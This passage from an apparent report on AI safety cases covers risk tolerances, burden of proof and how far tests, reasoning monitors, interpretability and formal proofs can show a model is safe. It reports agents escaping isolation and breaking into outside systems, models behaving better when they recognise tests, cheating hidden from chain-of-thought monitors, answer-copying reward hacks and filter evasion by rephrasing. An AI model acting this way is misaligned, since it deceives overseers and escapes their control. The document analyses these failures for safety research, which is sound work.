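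Buhl and colleagues found that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Some critics say safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and reviewers may not notice what the developer left out. After the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an official review proposed replacing them with "risk cases" that concentrate on how the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues want both safety cases and risk cases for AI, with outside experts arguing against the developer as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. But with either kind of document, an opponent with time and money to look for omissions would address the critics' main complaint.

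Feakins and colleagues' more basic criticism of AI safety cases is that developers mostly plan to write them after the model is finished. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash during tests. A safety case written at the end can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that approves a decision already made. This is a good reason to begin the case before training, when developers can still change the model.

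Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for much more capable systems. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, considers this impossible for models significantly more advanced than today's because the science is too immature. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

### Three kinds of argument, and a fourth for later

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments by why the harm would not happen. The AI system may be unable to cause it, safeguards may prevent it, or the system may be trusted not to cause it. They compare these to the reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who is incapable of stealing it, may be in jail, or may be free and able to steal it but still not do so.

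To argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, a developer first works out how someone might try to use it to cause one. The developer then designs harmless tasks that require the same abilities and trains the model to do them. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it lacks the abilities needed to cause the catastrophe. If the argument is sound, it holds even if somebody steals the model.

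The argument that an AI is too weak to do serious harm weakens as capability grows, because useful abilities and dangerous ones overlap, as they do in finding security flaws. Clymer and colleagues expect that any AI able to do half the cognitive work in a large economy would have some dangerous abilities too. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was too weak to do serious harm through hacking once it had rated the model as Critical in that area.

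The developer then has to argue that safeguards such as isolation, filters and monitoring would stop the model or its users from causing harm. That argument can fail while the model is still in the laboratory, as it did when OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. It also gets harder to defend as models get better at finding gaps their developers overlooked.

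Trust would be the best basis for deploying a system too capable to contain, but it is the hardest to justify. The developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations the tests left out, including very rare ones. The developer also has to rule out that the model is behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably take fundamental research advances.

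A fourth argument, for systems that people can no longer assess, is that a credible AI adviser says the system is safe. In the diamond example, this is like taking the word of the head of the security company. The argument works only if someone has already shown that the adviser is trustworthy, so it only postpones the hardest problem.

### A short case and its weakest step

The following sketch argues that safeguards will stop people from using a model to make a biological weapon. All the figures are invented.

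| | Claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | For twelve months after release, the chance that the model helps cause a biological attack killing at least 1,000 people is below 0.02% | The three sub-claims | Leaves out every other kind of harm |
| Sub-claim 1 | Nobody can run the model outside the developer's own computers | Security audit | The most capable states might still steal it |
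| Sub-claim 2 | Without safeguards, the chance would be about 1% | Experts expect ten serious attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success | Very few past attacks to compare with |
| Sub-claim 3 | The filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests | Tests by hired attackers | People may invent new tricks |

The developer multiplies the 1% risk by the 1% of requests that get through and gets 0.01%, half the risk it is willing to tolerate.

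The multiplication is the weakest step because it uses sub-claim 3, which is about requests, to support a top claim about people. A determined person whose request is blocked will rephrase it. If an attacker tries 100 versions, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one succeeds 63% of the time. If one answer is all the attacker needs, the risk is 0.63%, more than 30 times the tolerance.

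The developer could respond by closing an account after two blocked requests. Each attacker then has about a 2% chance of getting past the filter, and the overall risk is just under 0.02%, which leaves almost no margin. An attacker can also open another account, so the developer would need to check users' identities, which adds a sub-claim about how often those checks fail. If attackers share a trick that always works, counting attempts no longer helps.

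Mistakes like this are a reason to aim well below the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. Companies' own frameworks often omit such a margin.

### Risk tolerances in aviation, nuclear power and AI

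The 0.02% in the sketch is arbitrary. In older industries, a regulator sets the figure. The table below gives examples from aviation and nuclear power, taken from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

| Field | Harm | Highest acceptable probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Regulator's limit |
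| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" | Regulator's limits |
| AI: Buhl and colleagues | An event that kills at least 1,000 people | Below 1 in 10 million per year | Example in a sketch |
| AI: Clymer and colleagues | A catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 per deployment period | Example in a definition |
| AI: Lifland and colleagues | An existential catastrophe | Below 1 in 100 per month | Example in a tentative proposal |

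The figures use different units and need converting before comparison. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 330,000. If a deployment period lasts a year, the two smaller AI figures differ by a factor of 10,000. Even the stricter of them is only an illustration. At 1 in 1,000 per model, the 50 models in the earlier example would carry a total risk of about 5%.

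*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve developers and found none that stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Some developers define the harm but not the probability of it that they would accept. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI sets its line for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

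Companies rely on capability thresholds instead, which specify when a model needs stronger safeguards but not how much risk will remain. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They suggest that companies choose a risk tolerance, use it to set the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. A tolerance fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has just found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits, since the public bears most of the risk.

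Some developers avoid setting an absolute limit on risk by asking how much a new model adds to what already exists. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. But AI developers often compare their model with a competitor's latest one, so the baseline moves and small increases can add up, which Ziosi and colleagues compare to boiling a frog. If each of 25 successive releases raises the risk by 10%, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet the risk ends up almost eleven times as high as it started.

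Tolerances should also be stricter for worse harms. The figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch implies an average of 0.0001 deaths a year for an event that kills 1,000 people. The same average for extinction would require a limit of about 1 in 80 trillion per year, which no conceivable evidence could confirm. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator keeps reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works well for a chemical plant, but hardly any cost is disproportionate when the harm is extinction, so someone still has to set a numerical limit.

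### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, whether a developer can release a model depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can release it if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe. California's and New York's laws don't require developers to prove to an official that a model meets any limit before they release it.

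Bengio places the burden of proof on those who think advanced AI poses no serious danger, and he wants very strong evidence from them because the stakes are so high. He finds that many of the reassuring arguments he hears are intuitions without a chain of reasoning. He says nobody has a method that has been shown to control even current general-purpose systems satisfactorily, let alone a superintelligence.

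Developers can in principle meet the burden of showing that future AI is safe if the rule states how much risk is tolerable. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can meet a limit of one in a billion without showing that its planes will never crash. Opponents argue that a rule demanding proof is a ban because nobody can prove a technology safe, and they are right if the rule demands certainty. Without a stated tolerance, a regulator could always ask for more evidence, and a developer could always say that it had provided enough.

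There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers of the most capable models. They hold most of the evidence, and some of the possible harms are irreversible. The same rule would be excessive for a spam filter. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no science of safe AI* argues that safety standards should be proportional to what a system can do, since one general-purpose model can work in many dangerous settings at once. The EU's AI Act already does this crudely, by giving developers above its computing threshold the full duties unless they show that the risk is absent.

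A developer can show only that its own systems are safe, not that AI as a whole will be, because it doesn't control its rivals. Bengio separates the problem of controlling AI from the problem of coordinating people. A government or company could use even a perfectly controllable superintelligence to seize power, so showing that AI as a whole will be safe would require evidence about laws and institutions as well as models. Conversely, if everyone reliably refrained from building uncontrolled superintelligence, people could be safe from it without knowing how to control it.

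### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The best-known attempt to put the burden of proof on developers is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. By superintelligence it means AI that is far better than any person at almost every kind of mental work. It calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

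Of the five parts, the statement clearly specifies the systems and covers all users and all uses, but it gives no time period or risk tolerance. Its two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, partly make up for this. Scientists can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should have to accept. The public could make that judgement. Neither condition has a defined measure, though. The statement doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus, which scientists count, or whether the public of one country can consent on behalf of the rest.

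*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a US poll that the institute released at the same time. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that, because people who reject the status quo or have no opinion don't necessarily oppose a race. The 64% figure is better, and it still shows that a clear majority want to wait until scientists agree.

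*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a dispute over the statement. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, called it counterproductive. He argued that any practical version of the prohibition would look much less attractive than the statement, since enforcing it worldwide might take an organisation with almost unchecked power. He also didn't see how research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe", because researchers might need to build dangerous systems to learn how to make them safe. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to carry out.

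Ball's question about research is the harder one for the signatories. A prohibition that stopped all work on advanced AI could prevent scientists from ever reaching the consensus that would lift it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, describes the statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. On that reading, research on less capable systems could continue, but someone would have to decide in advance how close to superintelligence those systems may come. thezvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for an acceptably low risk, but someone would also have to set a number for that risk.

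What scientists would have to agree on also depends on how the scientific condition is worded. A 2026 petition, *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions but requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely", where the original has "will be". A method that worked for one careful developer might be enough to show that superintelligence can be done safely, but to show that it will be, scientists would also need good reason to expect every other developer to use the method.

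## How far tests, monitoring and proofs can support the claim

A developer who has defined "safe" still needs evidence that a model meets that definition, and tests are the most common kind. For example, staff might ask a model for help with a crime thousands of times and record how often it agrees. If it never agrees, they can use simple statistics to calculate the highest failure rate it could plausibly have.

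### What a clean record shows

Suppose that every use of a model has the same probability p of failure and that failures are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher than that, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of getting a clean record. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion at the same confidence level takes about three billion clean tests, and a single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7 billion.

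To show directly that a model has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a developer would need the equivalent of 300,000 years of use without one. Developers therefore have to test for the smaller failures that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a filter letting a dangerous request through.

### Why the tests are not independent

Ten thousand tests may contain much less information than the formula assumes. Suppose they consist of 100 situations, each worded in 100 ways, and that only the situation determines whether the model fails. The developer then has 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

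Failures cluster in particular situations. In one hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the hacking safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

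A separate search of about 481 million records from Anthropic's testing, training and other internal work found only four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems, or about one per 120 million records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traced all four to hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Most of the other records gave the model no comparable opportunity, so the average rate is a poor guide to how it behaves in a hacking test with an internet connection. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents, which shows that the value of a clean record depends on how well the search detects failures.

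A model can also answer the same question differently each time, because software chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions. When they took only the model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Innocent rewordings of a question sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer a hundredfold or more.

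Attackers' requests are nothing like a random sample of ordinary use, and a developer can't get a representative sample of tricks that nobody has invented yet.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers can estimate some rare failure rates without running billions of tests. Angell and colleagues used activation steering to make an unsafe version of a model, which gives harmful answers much more often. They then corrected for how much more likely the unsafe version was to give each answer:

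estimated risk = average of [h × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)]

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose that 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated risk is ½ × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would probably have included no harmful ones.

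The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, and it can miss harmful answers that the original model might give but the unsafe version almost never gives.

Another method estimates the risk from questions that nobody has asked yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, then tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added more questions. They found that the logarithm of this highest probability usually moves toward zero by about the same fraction each time the number of questions rises tenfold.

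| Number of questions | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |

When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They underestimated the risk from the worst question 34% of the time, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The method also assumes that real questions resemble the test questions, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their approach after each refusal.

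Developers also want to see examples of a rare failure to work out what causes it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to produce realistic examples of its own rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples answers until the behaviour appears and then trains the model on those examples. This baseline is little help when the behaviour is so rare that nobody has seen it.

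### Models that recognise tests

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make that assumption false.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked it which were tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

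In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, but they used different conversations, so the two sets of figures can't show a trend. The choice of conversations changed the models' ranking in Li and colleagues' comparison, where every model rated conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini. Asking a model directly shows only what it can recognise when prompted. It may never consider the question otherwise, or it may lie about the answer.

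Interpretability researchers can look for internal signs that a model is considering whether it is in a test, even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic found such signs in about 29% of the Claude Mythos Preview transcripts it examined. A later measure counts only cases where the awareness seems to have shaped a concrete choice. By that measure, the figure was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on whether those choices made the model's behaviour look better or worse.

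Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result from a small experiment on a newer model. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and its author calls the results very tentative.

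If the difference is real, ordinary tests could greatly understate how often a model takes shortcuts in real use. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 7% of the tests it recognises as tests and 34% of the time otherwise, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The developer would measure a rate of about 12%, little more than a third of the rate in real use. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

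Li and colleagues note that a model may also misbehave when it thinks it is in a simulation, because it thinks its actions have no consequences. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. This works less well for dangers that have not yet arisen in real use. Developers can also train a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. But to confirm that the training worked, they need either tests the model doesn't recognise or a way to change its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator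 that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can also look for bad behaviour in the reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models write out before they act. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one model read another's chain of thought to look for cheating on programming tasks. Reading the chain of thought could catch far more cheating than watching the model's actions alone, and a weaker model could monitor a stronger one.

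The obvious next step is to penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model, and published the results in October 2026. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measurement | Change during training |
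|---|---|
| Terms for cheating in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning cheating, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

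After this kind of training, it is therefore less reassuring when a monitor flags nothing. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its runs, and a monitor catches every shortcut that the model mentions. If the model mentions its shortcuts as often as at the start of Google's run, 1.2% of the runs that pass the monitor contain one, compared with 3.9% at the rate from the end. Finding an open plan to cheat is as useful as before.

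A model's reasoning may become less informative even if training never penalises it directly. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for using the phrase "ground truth" only in its final answers. The phrase almost disappeared from its reasoning too, but the model kept copying the correct answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH. OpenAI also warns that models' reasoning about how people grade or oversee them may not stay visible throughout training.

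Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it didn't exist yet. A developer relying on written reasoning should therefore measure this ability in each new model and check the reasoning against what the model does.

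### Whether results carry over to stronger models

Tests of today's models support a claim about future models only if both fail in similar ways. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important failure will be different. They expect nobody to survive the first attempt to defeat humanity by an AI powerful enough to succeed, so all testing has to happen on weaker systems. They argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no small version of the disaster to learn from.

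They also doubt that developers could learn enough from smaller failures. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, engineers who understood every component traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Investigators of the 2026 incidents found some causes, such as impossible tasks and a misconfigured internet connection. But these were the circumstances the models faced, and a stronger model might respond to them differently.

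In its 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind made the opposite working assumption, that progress will be roughly continuous, with no large leap in general ability from a small increase in computing power or research effort. Developers could then test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next. But the assumption doesn't specify how much time would pass between generations. If AI speeds up research, capabilities could improve smoothly from one model to the next and still rise so fast that people have only weeks to respond.

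Smooth progress in ability can also produce an abrupt change in danger. Suppose an AI must complete 50 steps in a row to escape its developer's control. If its success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95% and then to 99%, its chance of escaping rises from 0.5% to 8% and then to 61%. A developer that tested only complete escapes would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, which it could have predicted by measuring success on individual steps. DeepMind's assumption is therefore most useful to people who know which steps to measure, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone will know this.

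The two views lead to different predictions about the next few generations of models. If DeepMind is right, developers should be able to forecast a new model's failure rates from those of earlier models, serious failures should appear first in milder forms, and most fixes should keep working. Evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view would include a serious failure with no milder version beforehand, or safeguards that worked for several generations and then failed together.

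Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff saw a milder version of it, in which an agent used a message board and gained forbidden internet access, but people failed to act on it. The difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in peralice's experiment looks more like a sudden change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic has also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which its *System Card* (2026) attributes to greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents.

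A long run of successful forecasts would be evidence for continuity, but there are too few generations for strong statistical support. If a safety method has carried over to five new generations without failing, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing at the next is 45%. Even that figure depends on the next generation being like the previous five, which the two sides dispute. This similarity is more plausible when the steps between generations are small than when a new model is much stronger than anything its developer has tested.

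### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a model does or writes. A common tool is a probe, a simple formula that researchers train to detect a particular kind of information in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used probes to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in six models. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

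A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they already knew how it behaved outside tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Li and colleagues cite evidence that weakening signals of test awareness also changes safety-relevant behaviour in other models. This evidence includes the experiments in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*.

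Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested can strengthen a safety case considerably. If a model still behaves well after researchers suppress every sign of test awareness they can find, it is less likely to be behaving well only because it is being tested, though they may have missed some signs. Interpretability is better at finding a suspected problem than at showing that a model has no problems, because nobody has a complete list of what to look for. A probe that works on one model may fail on its successor. Outsiders can't run these checks on a commercial model unless the developer gives them access to its internals.

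### What a proof can guarantee

Mathematical proof seems to avoid the weakness of testing, because it can cover every possible case. Engineers already prove that some programs meet their specifications. Researchers have also proved limited properties of small neural networks, including prototypes that help aircraft avoid collisions. For example, they can prove that a network will never recommend a certain manoeuvre while another aircraft is within a certain range.

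Nobody can do the same for "this model will not cause a catastrophe", since that depends on people, computers and institutions that no theorem describes. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to narrow the problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system would have three parts:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
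2. A safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes.
3. A verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in the world model.

The proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out, and it doesn't have to explain how the AI thinks. Suppose an AI controls a power grid. For each change it proposes, it could supply a proof that no line will exceed its capacity. A simple program could reject any change without a valid proof, so people would not need to trust the AI, however capable it was.

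They would need to trust the world model. If it covers power lines but not staff, the proof does not rule out that the AI will persuade an engineer to switch off the checker. The probability of harm is at most:

P(harm) ≤ P(world model is wrong) + P(harm, if the world model is right)

If the proof limits the second term to one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the proof only guarantees that the total risk is at most about 1%. Anthropic's four incidents are examples of this kind of gap. The network was misconfigured, so a proof that the test software had no route to the internet would have relied on the false assumption that it was configured correctly.

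The other great obstacle has been the amount of work proofs require. In 2009, a team finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. AI is greatly reducing this work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, so an AI's proof that passes is as good as one written by a person.

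However, mathematicians already had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they knew exactly what the theorem said. For safety, somebody has to decide what to prove. Suppose that verifying a piece of software takes five person-years for the specification and 20 for the proof, and that AI cuts the proof work by 99%. The total falls from 25 person-years to 5.2, nearly all of it spent on the specification. AI can help write that too, but no checker can confirm that a specification captures what people want.

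Proofs that take less work to produce are therefore most useful for software with a clearly defined job, such as the systems that isolate an agent or control access to a model's weights. A proof about an isolation system is just as valid for a stronger model, whereas tests of a model's good intentions become less convincing as the model gets better at recognising when it is being tested. A stronger model may still find a way around the proof's assumptions, for example by exploiting a hardware flaw.

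### The evidence compared

| Evidence | Claim it can support | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test results | The failure rate in uses like the tests is probably below 3/n | The tests share a weakness, or real use differs from them |
| Forecasts of rare failures | Failures will reach roughly a certain level as use grows | Attackers adapt, or new kinds of use appear |
| Tests that resemble real use | Good behaviour doesn't depend on obvious signs of a test | The model notices subtler signs |
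| Searches of past records | Known kinds of incident have been rare | The search misses records or doesn't recognise an incident |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The model rarely plans harm openly | The model acts without mentioning its plans |
| Interpretability | The model contains or uses particular information | Researchers look for the wrong thing, or a probe misses it |
| Results from earlier models | A slightly stronger model will probably behave similarly | Abilities or tendencies change suddenly |
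| Formal proof | A precise property holds under stated assumptions | The specification or an assumption is wrong |
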